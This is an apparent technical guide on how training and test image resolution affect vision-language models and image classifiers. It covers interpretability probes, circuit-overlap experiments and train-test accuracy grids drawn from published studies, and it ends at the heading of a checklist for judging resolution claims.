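The table shows what each explanation predicts for the 448-pixel model compared with the 336-pixel one. The experimenter trains each probe on the model's activations to predict the day on the notice.

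| Test | Better input | Stronger old circuit | Different circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the visual tokens | More accurate | About the same | Could go either way |
| Probe at the last text position | More accurate, in step with the visual tokens | More accurate, even if the visual tokens are no clearer | May improve at different layers |
| Patch the old circuit's heads in each model | Transfers a similar share of the answer | Transfers a larger share | Transfers a smaller share |
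| Overlap between the heads that matter | As high as between seeds | As high as between seeds | Lower than between seeds |
| Give the old model larger letters on its own grid | It catches up | It stays behind | It stays behind |

The last test needs only a 1,008-pixel square crop from the notice board file, shrunk to 336 pixels. Its letters are then 8 pixels tall, the same height as in the full 448-pixel image, and the old model can process it on the grid it was trained on. Because the crop also removes distracting content, the experimenter should paint over the same content in the new model's image.

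The explanations can both be true, because a new circuit in the encoder may give the language model clearer input. The answer therefore depends on whether the circuit is traced from the encoder or only from the language model. A new encoder circuit is less likely after the light retraining by Luo and colleagues, which updated only the encoder's position table, than after PaliGemma's continued pretraining. Measuring head overlap can also miss a new circuit that connects the same heads differently.

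### Layer-by-layer probes in convolutional networks

Older evidence that training resolution affects internal processing comes from convolutional networks. Each layer in these networks combines values from a small neighbourhood, so later layers draw on larger areas of the image. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained copies of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, at three image sizes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, so enlarging the images added no detail. They then trained a probe on each layer to predict the image's class.

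| Training and test size | Accuracy | Where the probes improved |
|---|---|---|
| 32 px | 84.64% | Mainly in the first two thirds of the network |
| 224 px | 92.79% | Most evenly across the layers |
| 1,024 px | 86.77% | Mainly in the second half |

A further test showed that object size mattered more than image size. When Richter and colleagues placed each 32-pixel photograph on a black 160-pixel canvas, the pattern was very similar to the one for 32-pixel images. Enlarging the photographs to 160 pixels gave a very different pattern.

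Richter and colleagues explain the shift by the receptive field $r_l$, the width of the largest area of the image that can affect one value in layer $l$. It depends on the layer's kernel width $k_l$ and on the strides $s_i$ of earlier layers, which are the steps by which their kernels move:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

(The paper prints $k_l - 2$, but only $k_l - 1$ gives the 252 pixels it reports for the VGG19 network.) In the related VGG16, the receptive field is 32 pixels at the sixth convolutional layer and 40 at the seventh. With 32-pixel images, the eighth layer is therefore the first whose input has a receptive field larger than the image. The probes barely improved from that layer on.

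ResNet18 also has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These let later layers keep contributing, but the mismatch still lowered accuracy. A variant with a receptive field of 109 pixels instead of 413 scored 91.95 percent on the 32-pixel images, compared with 84.61 percent for the standard version.

Richter and colleagues found similar shifts in VGG16 and ResNet50, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one network. But the probes show only where the class becomes easy to read from the activations, not how the layers compute it. A layer can be necessary for that computation even if its probe is no more accurate than the previous layer's.

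The receptive-field explanation doesn't apply to vision transformers, because their first attention layer can already combine patches from anywhere in the image or tile. But transformers have residual connections, so their layers could also divide the work differently after training at another image size. However, a retrained VLM usually starts from existing weights, which may preserve the layers' old roles.

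The experimental method is easier to transfer. A VLM study can use the same probes and separate object size from canvas size in the same way. Richter and colleagues warn that their results are unlikely to generalise to tasks where objects vary more in size and position, and reading a line on a notice board is such a task.

### Feature maps and similarity scores

*Scaling Vision Pre-Training to 4K Resolution* (Shi, Li et al., 2025) compares the features of an encoder pretrained at high resolution with those of an encoder applied to image tiles. The high-resolution encoder, PS3, starts from SigLIP's weights and learns to match regions of images up to 3,780 pixels wide with captions of those regions. The tiled encoder is the original SigLIP, used with two methods. AnyRes encodes each tile separately, and S² combines the tile features with features from smaller versions of the image.

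Shi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most, to turn each model's features at 3,780 pixels into a colour map. The AnyRes map was noisy and the S² map was blurry, while PS3's showed sharp edges and small text on banners. They suggest that AnyRes may be noisy because each tile lacks the context of the whole image, and they attribute the blur in the S² map to low-resolution features that partly dominate the analysis.

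The maps don't predict how well a VLM will do with each encoder. At 1,512 pixels, the highest resolution at which Shi and colleagues could test all three, S² averaged 60.8 over seven benchmarks and AnyRes 56.3, despite the blur in the S² map. PS3 averaged 63.2, but besides being trained at a different resolution from AnyRes, it can also attend to a small version of the whole image while encoding a region. Adding that feature raised PS3's average by 8.8 points, more than its 6.9-point lead over AnyRes.

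Training a VLM can itself make an encoder's map noisier. Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues (2026), in *RADIO1D*, compared C-RADIOv4-H before and after fine-tuning as part of a VLM. The original maps followed the shapes in each picture, while the later ones were dispersed and noisy. They also measured how similar the features at different token positions were, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

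$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

$X$ and $Y$ contain the vectors at two positions for a large set of images. $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of images at the first position, and $L$ contains the same for the second. HSIC measures how closely $K$ and $L$ match. CKA is 1 when they match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average CKA between different positions fell from 0.281 to 0.035 after fine-tuning.

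Heinrich and colleagues suggest that VLM training makes an encoder less spatially coherent in exchange for better alignment with language. They measured this without changing the resolution, so their result shows how much VLM training alone can change an encoder. If the maps of a 336-pixel model and a 448-pixel model look different, the experimenter therefore has to check whether extra training at 336 pixels changes the 336-pixel model's maps as much.

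Maps and similarity scores describe activations without testing how the model uses them. Suppose each visual token consists of two numbers, $a \cdot g$ and $\ell_i$. The signal $g$ is the same at every position, for example whether the scene is indoors, and $\ell_i$ is specific to position $i$. If all these signals are independent and have equal variance, the CKA between two positions over many images is approximately

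$$\frac{a^4}{a^4 + 1}$$

Reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers CKA from 0.5 to 0.06. If the next layer doubles its weight on the first number, its output is exactly the same as before, so similarity can fall sharply while the computation stays the same. In this simplified case, reducing $a$ from 0.79 to 0.44 would be enough to lower CKA from 0.281 to 0.035.

Conversely, two language models could receive identical features from an encoder and use different ones to answer the same question. To find out which features a model uses, an experimenter has to change them and observe the output.

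### Circuit changes under fine-tuning

No published study appears to compare the circuits of the same VLM trained at two resolutions. *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers both a 224-pixel encoder and a design that adds tiles from a larger image. But the tiled design has an extra set of adapters, which could also cause differences between their circuits. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of training.

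In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval heads, which are attention heads that help a model find relevant evidence in a long input. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the evidence, minus that attention when the question was replaced with "N/A". Of the 58 highest-scoring heads for text in Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 were also among the top heads in Qwen3-8B, its text-only predecessor. Two random sets of that size would share about three heads. Vision-language training had therefore preserved most of the retrieval heads for text.

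The top heads can also change with input length while the weights stay the same. On average across six models, only 60 percent of the top image-retrieval heads at 8,000 tokens were still in the top group at 128,000. For text, the figure was 71 percent. That is lower than the 79 percent of heads that Qwen3-VL-8B shared with Qwen3-8B, although the tasks and models differed. Yet when Li and colleagues disabled the heads found at 8,000 tokens, image-retrieval accuracy on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens fell to zero. Low overlap between two lists of heads is therefore weak evidence that the model has switched to a different circuit.

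Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, compared 18 language, vision-language and audio-visual models, some of which had developed from others in the set. Every adapted model's head scores remained strongly correlated with those of its predecessor. To test whether a model needs its top heads, they set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the resulting score $t$ with $\bar{r}$, the average score after disabling equally many random heads in the same layers:

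$$E = \bar{r} - t$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also accepts sound and video, disabling the top heads cut accuracy on questions about a spoken number from 98.3 percent to zero. Disabling random heads left accuracy at 96.9 percent, so $E$ was 96.9 points. The two studies show that adding images or sound to a language model usually preserves its retrieval heads.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the explanation that training strengthens an existing circuit. It found that visual instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a language model to answer questions about images, mainly connects images to concepts already present in the model's middle layers. Training only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5's language model gave 98.9 percent of the fully trained model's score. Training only the other layers, about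 two thirds of the network, gave 93.7 percent. Changes in the middle layers are therefore enough for a good score, but full training may reach a similar score in a different way.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) found signs that training also gives existing components new uses. The paper compared Llama 3.1 8B with LLaVA-More, a VLM built on it, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many simpler features. About 5 percent of the features responded to images and were among the quarter whose directions had changed most. Removing one of these features, associated with "above", lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on questions about that relation and by 0.1 points on general questions.

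The VLM therefore relied on that feature for spatial questions. But Llama may have had a similar feature for spatial language, and selecting the quarter of features that changed most would pick out some features even if all of them had barely changed. The evidence also comes from a single model.

Fine-tuning can also create new circuits. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) studies mathematical tasks that language models did poorly on before fine-tuning. New circuits appeared afterwards, mainly through changes in the edges between components. The paper argues that earlier findings may not apply when a model performs poorly at first. By that reasoning, LLaVA-1.5 might keep its circuit for text it already reads at 336 pixels and form a new one for a task it used to fail.

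### A comparison with several seeds

Even two models trained at the same resolution may have different circuits, so a study of resolution has to measure that variation first. PaliGemma's scores varied little between seeds, but similar scores can come from different circuits. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) finds that the layers whose heads focus on images vary by model. However, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) finds a cluster of image-retrieval heads in the same middle layers of four InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models trained by different organisations. The paper does not determine whether the architecture or the training explains the match. Models in both families build on Qwen3 language models, so the heads may have a common origin.

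A minimum design for LLaVA-1.5 would train the original model further in several runs at 336 pixels and equally many at 448, with the same examples and a different seed for each run. The 336-pixel runs control for the extra training and show how much circuits vary between seeds. Starting every run from the same weights makes the models easier to compare. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model corresponds to head 5 in another only if both were trained from the same weights.

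The experimenter then finds the important heads in each model at its own resolution, which avoids the off-distribution activations that a resize can cause. If $\bar{O}_{\text{within}}$ is the average overlap between models trained at the same resolution and $\bar{O}_{\text{between}}$ the average between models trained at different ones, the effect of resolution is

$$\Delta = \bar{O}_{\text{within}} - \bar{O}_{\text{between}}$$

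Suppose models trained at the same resolution share 46 of their top 58 heads on average. If models trained at different resolutions share 45, there is little sign that resolution changed the circuit, but if they share 25, the difference is far larger.

Four seeds per resolution are enough for a simple significance test. There are 35 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four. If the real division by resolution gives a larger $\Delta$ than the other 34, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. With three seeds per resolution, there are only ten divisions, so that probability can't fall below 10 percent.

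With light retraining, the computing time is manageable. At the speeds Luo and colleagues report, four runs at each resolution would take about 160 hours, or just under a week, on eight consumer graphics cards.

Overlap between the models' heads still needs a causal test. In each model, the experimenter can patch between "Closed Monday" and "Closed Sunday" at its own resolution and measure the share of the answer that the patch transfers. The experimenter can also disable the heads found at 336 pixels in the 448-pixel models, and disable random heads from the same layers as a control. If disabling the 336-pixel heads does equal damage at both resolutions, the 448-pixel models still depend on them, even if they no longer rank near the top. The experimenter should choose heads on one set of notices and test them on another, as Wang and colleagues did with their examples.

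The 448-pixel models also process 448 more visual tokens than the 336-pixel ones, and Li and colleagues found that input length alone can change which heads rank highest. They tested a sixteenfold increase in length, so the effect here may be much smaller. To estimate it, the experimenter can add 448 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompts of the 336-pixel models and find the important heads again. This matches the length of the input but not the number of visual tokens. If $\Delta$ is much larger than the change caused by the added text, the longer input is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the circuits.

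## Cross training resolution with test resolution in one grid

In a train-test grid, the experimenter trains one model at each resolution and tests every model at every resolution. With $A(s,t)$ in row $s$ and column $t$, the diagonal holds the matched comparison, each row is an inference-time sweep of one set of weights, and each column compares different weights on the same images.

Many resolution studies fill in only part of the grid. The *Res-Bench* sweep by Li and colleagues, for example, gives a single row per model. A full grid with $k$ resolutions needs $k$ training runs and $k^2$ evaluations. Evaluation usually takes far less compute than training, so an experimenter who has already trained the models can add the off-diagonal cells with little extra compute. A row for the starting weights is also useful because it shows whether retraining helped at all.

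### Object size in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide an early example. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, trained copies of the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several sizes and tested each copy at all of them. Part of their grid, in percent correct, looks like this:

| Trained at | Tested at 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
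|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 69.6 | 65.8 |
| 224 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| 384 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 75.2 | 78.2 | 78.8 |

None of these networks did best at its own training size. The network trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0 on 224-pixel images and 78.4 on 288-pixel ones. A network trained at 160 pixels scored 77.3 on 224-pixel images, slightly higher than the one trained at that size. For a step from 224 to 384 pixels, the inference effect is +0.7, the weight-change effect is +0.5 and the matched retraining effect is +1.2. LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, got worse when it received larger images without retraining.

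The explanation lies in how the training software crops photographs. During training, it picks a random region and enlarges it to the network's input size, so the network sees many close-ups. At test time, it resizes the whole photograph to slightly more than the input size and takes the middle. For a square photograph, the ratio of an object's apparent size at test time to its size in training is

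$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma \cdot \frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the width of the random region as a share of the photograph's width, $K_{\text{image}}$ is the size of the resized test photograph and $K_{\text{train}}$ is the input size in training. The second factor is about 1.15, and $\sigma$ varies from 0.28 to 1. If the region is half as wide as the photograph, a dog in it looks about 1.7 times as large in training as at test time. Averaged over all crops, the ratio of test size to training size is about 0.80. Enlarging the test image by 1/0.80, or 1.25, should therefore restore the usual object size in training. For a network trained at 224 pixels, this gives 280 pixels, close to the best size in the table.

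Touvron and colleagues checked this by repeating the grid with random crops of a fixed size, which don't enlarge the objects. With these crops, the network trained at 224 pixels lost 2.9 points when tested at 384, falling from 74.6 to 71.7, instead of gaining 0.7. Whether the higher test resolution helped or hurt the same architecture therefore depended on how the training software cropped the photographs.

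The change in cropping had another effect that Touvron and colleagues don't separate from the first. Random enlargement also exposes a network to objects at many sizes, which could make it more tolerant of any resize. A network trained at 64 pixels scored 55.3 percent on 224-pixel images when its training included random enlargement and 21.7 percent when it didn't, which suggests that this tolerance matters.

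The grid can also miss small changes in accuracy between the test resolutions it includes. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy rose overall but fell at each multiple of 32, where the network's final activation map changes size. They therefore tested only multiples of 32. Test resolutions for a VLM should be chosen with the same care near the points where its configuration changes.

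### Retraining only the last layers

A grid shows that a model does badly at another resolution, but not how much of the model would have to change to do well there. Touvron and colleagues investigated this by tuning only the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer at the test resolution. The classifier turns the final features into a choice of class, and the batch normalisation layer rescales activations using averages from training.

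| Trained → tested | No tuning | Classifier tuned | Both tuned | Whole network trained at the test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 → 224 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| 224 → 384 | 77.7 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| 128 → 384 | 69.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| 224 → 64 | 29.4 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 63.2 |

For the two moderate increases, light tuning did at least as well as training the whole network at the test size. The extra training alone doesn't explain this, because the same tuning at 224 pixels raised the 224-pixel network's score only from 77.0 to 77.1. Training at 224 pixels and tuning at 384 also took less time than training at 384 throughout, 151.5 hours on one graphics card compared with 348.5.

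The frozen layers evidently still produced useful features for moderately larger images. The last layers had to adjust because the network averages its features over the whole image before classifying it. It averages a 7×7 grid at 224 pixels but only a 2×2 grid at 64 pixels. With so few values, 29.8 percent of the averages were zero at 64 pixels, compared with 0.5 percent at 224 pixels, so the classifier received inputs unlike those in training.

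On 64-pixel images, light tuning closed only about a third of the gap to a network trained at that size. The earlier layers probably needed to change as well. How much retraining a model needs therefore depends on how far the test resolution is from the training resolution, and on whether it is higher or lower.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers are closer to the encoders in VLMs. In *ResFormer*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a separate copy of pretrained DeiT-S, a small transformer for classifying ImageNet photographs, at each of five image sizes from 96 to 384 pixels. They tested the copies on images from 80 to 576 pixels, resizing the table of position vectors by interpolation for each test size.

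Every copy lost accuracy quickly on smaller images. The copy tuned at 384 pixels scored 6.18 points lower at 224 than at 384, and fell below 30 percent on much smaller images. As images got larger, the 128-pixel copy stopped improving at about 256 pixels. It scored 75.26 on 224-pixel images, 4.57 points below the model trained at 224.

At 1,024 pixels, the model trained at 224 scored 31.45 percent, while the one trained at 384, closer to the test size, scored 67.61 percent. Test sizes outside the training range can therefore vary widely in difficulty, so a grid should include several sizes beyond the largest training size.

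DeiT-S lost 1.73 points between 224 and 384 pixels, while ResNet-50 gained 0.7. DeiT-S's position vectors are a likely reason. Tian and colleagues' own model, ResFormer, follows DeiT's training settings but computes its position signals with small convolutions, so they change smoothly with image size. Trained only at 224 pixels, the small ResFormer scored 80.83 at that size, one point above DeiT-S. The gap was much wider at test sizes that differed from the training size: ResFormer scored 73.26 against 63.86 at 640 pixels, and 57.80 against 17.55 at 96 pixels.

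A grid can also test how much training at the new resolution a model needs. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) compared three versions of a large vision transformer on classification and pixel labelling at several test sizes. One version was trained at 224 pixels, one at 416, and one at 224 and then for another 10,000 iterations at 416. The version trained only at 416 did best across the range, but its training took about three times as much computation as training at 224. The version with the short high-resolution phase was almost as good and took a fraction of that computation, so training for the released DINOv2 models ended with a short phase at 518 pixels.

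Each test resolution had its own linear classifier, trained on the frozen features. The off-diagonal scores, where training and test resolutions differ, are therefore more comparable to the tuned-classifier column for ResNet-50 than to results from a plain resize. They show whether the features remain useful at another resolution, but a finished model would have to handle the change without a new classifier, which the grid doesn't test.

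### A grid for biomedical VLMs

Chen, Burgess and colleagues (2025) built grids of training and test resolution for VLMs in *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned all the weights of the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on either low-resolution or native-resolution images, and tested both models on both kinds. In their Subcellular task, the model has to identify the type of human cell in a microscope image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels.

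| Subcellular accuracy | Tested at low resolution | Tested at native resolution |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.80 | 3.85 |
| Fine-tuned at low resolution | 91.80 | 64.35 |
| Fine-tuned at native resolution | 48.50 | 97.20 |

When resolution changes from low to native, the inference effect is 64.35 − 91.80, or −27.45 points. The weight-change effect is 97.20 − 64.35, or +32.85 points, and the two add up to a matched retraining effect of +5.40. Testing only the low-resolution model would show the 27-point drop on native images, while comparing only the two matched models would show the 5-point gain but miss how badly each model handles the other's images.

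The effects also depend on which model the comparison starts from. Switching the native-resolution model to low-resolution images lowers the score by 48.70 points, and retraining at low resolution recovers 43.30 of them.

The same calculations for all seven tasks show how much the pattern varies. Compound uses microscope images of cells exposed to different chemicals, Cervical involves identifying the type of lesion in a cervical smear, and WSI contains questions about tissue slides. VQA-RAD, PathVQA and SLAKE contain questions about X-rays, scans and pathology images. The training resolution comes first in the column headings.

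| Task | Low, low | Low, native | Native, low | Native, native | Inference effect | Weight-change effect | Matched effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcellular | 91.80 | 64.35 | 48.50 | 97.20 | −27.45 | +32.85 | +5.40 |
| Compound | 72.30 | 29.00 | 46.30 | 79.10 | −43.30 | +50.10 | +6.80 |
| Cervical | 96.37 | 82.90 | 80.83 | 98.45 | −13.47 | +15.55 | +2.08 |
| WSI | 60.95 | 58.91 | 54.45 | 61.49 | −2.04 | +2.58 | +0.54 |
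| VQA-RAD | 30.93 | 29.58 | 38.54 | 42.49 | −1.35 | +12.91 | +11.56 |
| PathVQA | 20.81 | 19.20 | 18.65 | 24.88 | −1.61 | +5.68 | +4.07 |
| SLAKE | 56.63 | 52.48 | 54.74 | 60.23 | −4.15 | +7.75 | +3.60 |

The contrast between the experiments is even greater on Compound than on Subcellular. Giving the low-resolution model native images lowers its score by 43.30 points, but when training and test resolutions match, native resolution scores 6.80 points higher than low resolution. All seven tasks show a loss in the first comparison and a gain in the second.

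Chen and colleagues found similar effects in three other models. On Subcellular, the inference effect was between −24 and −27 points for InternVL 2.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL 7B, and the matched effect was between +2 and +6 points.

They also conclude that lowering the resolution at inference does more damage than raising it. The results on Subcellular, Cervical and WSI support this, but on Compound the model trained at low resolution lost 43.30 points on native-resolution images, while the model trained at native resolution lost 32.80 on low-resolution ones. Which change does more damage seems to depend on the task.

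To compare tasks, it helps to reduce the mismatch to a single number, the average of the matched cells minus the average of the mismatched ones:

$$M = \frac{A(s,s) + A(t,t)}{2} - \frac{A(s,t) + A(t,s)}{2}$$

This cancels any general advantage of one model or image size over the other. The penalty is 38.1 points on both Subcellular and Compound, 15.5 on Cervical and 4.5 on WSI. For ResNet-50 at 128 and 224 pixels, it is 4.6 points.

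### The exception on VQA-RAD

On most of these tasks, the model fine-tuned on each kind of image does best on that kind. On VQA-RAD, however, the native-resolution model does better on both kinds. It scores 38.54 on low-resolution images, compared with 30.93 for the model fine-tuned on them.

Qwen2-VL's matched effect of +11.56 is the largest of the seven, but most of it comes from harm done by the low-resolution training rather than a benefit from native resolution. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 39.25 on low-resolution images and 39.65 on native ones. Fine-tuning at low resolution lowered its score on low-resolution images by 8.32 points, while fine-tuning at native resolution raised its score on native images by only 2.84.

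The same harm appears in all four models, so it is unlikely to come from one bad training run. The cause may be that low-resolution scans hide the findings needed to answer some questions, so training on them rewards guessing from the wording of the question. Chen and colleagues don't test this. A control model trained on the same questions with blank images would show whether guessing alone produces a similar drop.

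Results also depend on which parameters are updated. Before the main experiments, Chen and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on VQA-RAD, training at native resolution and testing at low resolution. Full fine-tuning scored 38.54 and LoRA 30.22, a difference of more than 8 points in this one cell of the grid.

### Lost detail or a different scale

The native-resolution model's drop from 97.20 to 48.50 on Subcellular may be due to lost detail or to the smaller image scale and token grid. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues enlarged the low-resolution images to their native size using several resizing methods. Lanczos resampling, which computes each new pixel as a weighted combination of nearby ones, gave the best results, with accuracy of 93.1 percent on Subcellular and 75.2 percent on Compound.

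The paper doesn't state plainly which model produced these scores, and the conclusion depends on it.

| Which model took the test | What the Subcellular scores would mean | What the Compound scores would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The native-resolution model, without further training | Restoring the size recovers 44.6 of the 48.7 points lost; missing detail costs 4.1 | It recovers 28.9 of 32.8; missing detail costs 3.9 |
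| A new model fine-tuned on the enlarged images | Enlargement adds 1.3 points to the low-resolution model's 91.8; detail adds another 4.1 | It adds 2.9 to 72.3; detail adds another 3.9 |

Chen and colleagues use the test to advise users who have only low-resolution images, which fits the first reading better. If that reading is right, about nine tenths of the fall comes from image scale and token layout, not from lost detail. The second reading would make the test similar to the control in PaliGemma's retraining study and would leave the fall to 48.50 unexplained.

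Scale could matter so much in microscopy because a microscope at a fixed magnification always shows a cell of a given size at the same number of pixels. Photographs are taken from many distances, so a model trained on them sees the same kind of object at many sizes. Cell types may differ in size, so a model fine-tuned only on images at one magnification could use size as a clue, and shrinking an image would then make one type look like another. One could test this by fine-tuning a version on randomly rescaled images and checking whether the mismatch penalty shrinks, much as random enlargement made ResNet-50 more tolerant.

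The results for InternVL 2.5 don't fit this explanation easily. Cervical images measure 2,048 by 1,536 pixels (4:3). InternVL matches its tile grid to an image's proportions, so under any tile limit from 6 to 47, the size of a 4:3 image doesn't affect its grid. If Chen and colleagues kept the proportions when they shrank the images and used a limit in that range, the low-resolution and native versions reached the model with the same number of tokens and the same lesion size, and differed only in sharpness. Yet the InternVL trained at native resolution fell from 99.12 to 83.47 on low-resolution images, and the one trained at low resolution fell from 97.25 to 84.68 on native ones.

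Under those assumptions, unfamiliar sharpness alone lowered InternVL's score by 12 to 16 points. But if the low-resolution images were square, for example, the tile grid would also have changed. The saved preprocessing output for a few images would show whether it did.

### Train on a mixture of resolutions

A model trained on several resolutions adds another row to the grid. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2-VL on samples that were half low resolution and half native resolution.

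| Fine-tuned on | Subcellular, low | Subcellular, native | Compound, low | Compound, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 91.80 | 64.35 | 72.30 | 29.00 |
| Native resolution | 48.50 | 97.20 | 46.30 | 79.10 |
| Half of each | 78.55 | 95.20 | 58.80 | 78.00 |

On native images, the mixed model came within 2.00 points of the native-resolution model on Subcellular and 1.10 on Compound. On low-resolution images, it did far better than the native-resolution model but was more than 13 points behind the low-resolution model on both tasks. Chen and colleagues recommend combining mixed training with native-resolution inference, and the grid supports this. It gives less support to using the mixed model on low-resolution images when a model trained only on those is available.

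The paper also reports each model's score on a mixture of the two kinds of image. If half the test images are of each kind, this score should be close to the average of the two separate scores. For the native-resolution model on Subcellular, the separate scores of 48.50 and 97.20 average 72.85, which matches the reported score. For the mixed model, the average is 86.88 but the reported score is 90.48. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the separate scores are a safer guide.

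ResFormer also used a mixture, of 128, 160 and 224 pixels. The row for the mixture is the best at every size, including sizes that were absent from training:

| Small ResFormer trained at | Tested at 128 | 160 | 224 | 384 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.47 | 77.06 | 76.89 | 69.55 | 45.25 |
| 160 | 75.05 | 78.06 | 79.19 | 74.86 | 54.77 |
| 224 | 71.35 | 76.99 | 80.83 | 80.65 | 73.26 |
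| All three | 78.24 | 80.39 | 82.16 | 82.72 | 80.72 |

The mixture had an advantage, however, because Tian and colleagues put three copies of every photograph into each training batch, one per size, and added a loss term that pulls the features of the smaller copies towards those of the larger ones. When they instead used one size per batch, without the extra term, the model scored 75.70, 78.31 and 80.32 at the three training sizes, within about half a point of the single-size models. Most of the gain at the training sizes therefore came from how they combined the copies rather than from variety in size alone.

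Three copies also require more computation. Tian and colleagues controlled for this by shortening the mixed training from 300 passes over the data to 200, which took about as long as the full training at 224 pixels. The mixed model still scored 0.83 points higher on 224-pixel images.

Comparing Chen and colleagues' mixed model with one fine-tuned on only the native-resolution half of its data would show whether the low-resolution half contributed to its score on native images. If the native-only model also scored about 95 on Subcellular, the low-resolution samples would have made the mixed model more tolerant of small images without improving its accuracy on large ones.

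Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026), in *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, study this problem for datasets in which each image exists at only one resolution. They measure an image's influence by how much adding it to the training data shifts the distribution of weights that training could produce. If $KL_h$ is the influence of a high-resolution image and $KL_l$ that of its low-resolution version, they derive approximate bounds:

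$$(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2 \le \frac{KL_h}{KL_l} \le (1+\sqrt{\rho})^2$$

Restoring the missing detail to a low-resolution image changes the loss by an amount that varies across the models training could produce. The ratio $\rho$ is the variance of that change divided by the variance of the loss on the low-resolution image, both taken across those models. If $\rho$ is 0.04, the high-resolution image has between 0.64 and 1.44 times the influence of the low-resolution one. If $\rho$ is 1, the range is 0 to 4. A low-resolution image therefore has nearly the same influence as the original when the missing detail hardly affects the loss, even if the two look very different.

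An image that influences training doesn't necessarily improve the model, since it can shift the weights in an unhelpful direction. In experiments with a vision transformer and a convolutional network, Frehr and colleagues found that low-resolution data can improve accuracy on high-resolution images when high-resolution training data are scarce. They tested their models only at high resolution, so their study doesn't show how the same mixture affects accuracy on low-resolution images.

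### What the biomedical grids leave open

In Chen and colleagues' study, "training" means fine-tuning. Qwen2-VL had already learned to process images of many sizes, so neither resolution was necessarily new to its encoder or language model. The mismatch penalty shows that fine-tuning on one size made the model specialise in it, but not how a VLM would behave if its whole training, including that of the encoder, had used a single size. Fine-tuning on one resolution may have narrowed the range of sizes the model learned to handle in pretraining. Testing the fine-tuned models on general photographs at both sizes would help reveal whether that narrowing extends beyond the biomedical tasks.

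The paper also doesn't give the low resolution in pixels, which makes the 38-point penalty hard to interpret. In Qwen2-VL, a native Subcellular image has more than 5,000 visual tokens, compared with 1,369 at 1,024 pixels and 64 at 224, so the penalty could come from a roughly fourfold reduction in tokens or a roughly eightyfold one. The native sizes also differ between datasets, from about 750 by 400 pixels for PathVQA to about 3,000 by 4,000 for WSI, whose slides Chen and colleagues had already shrunk to fit in memory. PathVQA's small penalty may just reflect a smaller change in resolution.

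Even a complete grid with known sizes contains only scores. The mixed model could get the same scores by learning one computation that tolerates changes in scale or by switching between two according to image size, as an early RADIO encoder did. The grid alone also could not have located ResNet-50's problem near the output. The evidence for that came from the model's recovery after light tuning of particular layers.

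## Judge a published claim about resolution

A published resolution study usually either tests one model at several resolutions or compares two models, each tested at the resolution it was trained on. The reader has to work out which experiment the researchers ran.

### Why people confuse the two experiments

Testing one model at several image sizes and retraining it at each size both produce a score for each size. On text-reading tasks, both scores often rise as images get larger, so a reader who confuses the two experiments may never see a result that reveals the mistake. The usual wording is also ambiguous, since "accuracy at 448 pixels" can refer to a model trained at that size or to one tested at it. The number may also refer to a file size, an encoder's input size or a proxy for the number of visual tokens.

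Dynamic resolution has made it harder to see whether a model was retrained at a new resolution or only tested at it. Running LLaVA-1.5 at 448 pixels requires stretching its position table, so the experimenter at least knows that the model has left its training range. A model with dynamic resolution needs only a new number in a settings file, and the same setting can control both training and testing. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Huawei VLM that combines an image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL with a Qwen3 language model. One table compares three sets of weights, trained with upper limits of 1,280, 3,072 and 4,096 visual tokens per image. Another experiment tests a single set of weights at those three limits and three others. The setting is called max_pixels in both.

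Researchers can also be tempted to test a resize and draw conclusions about training, because a resize needs only another evaluation, while retraining needs a new training run for each image size. Comparing released checkpoints at several resolutions avoids those training runs, but the checkpoints often differ in other ways, as PaliGemma's do in their training data and text length.

Finally, many readers can't check the training range because the paper doesn't give it, as with the low resolution in the biomedical grids.

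### Five questions, in order

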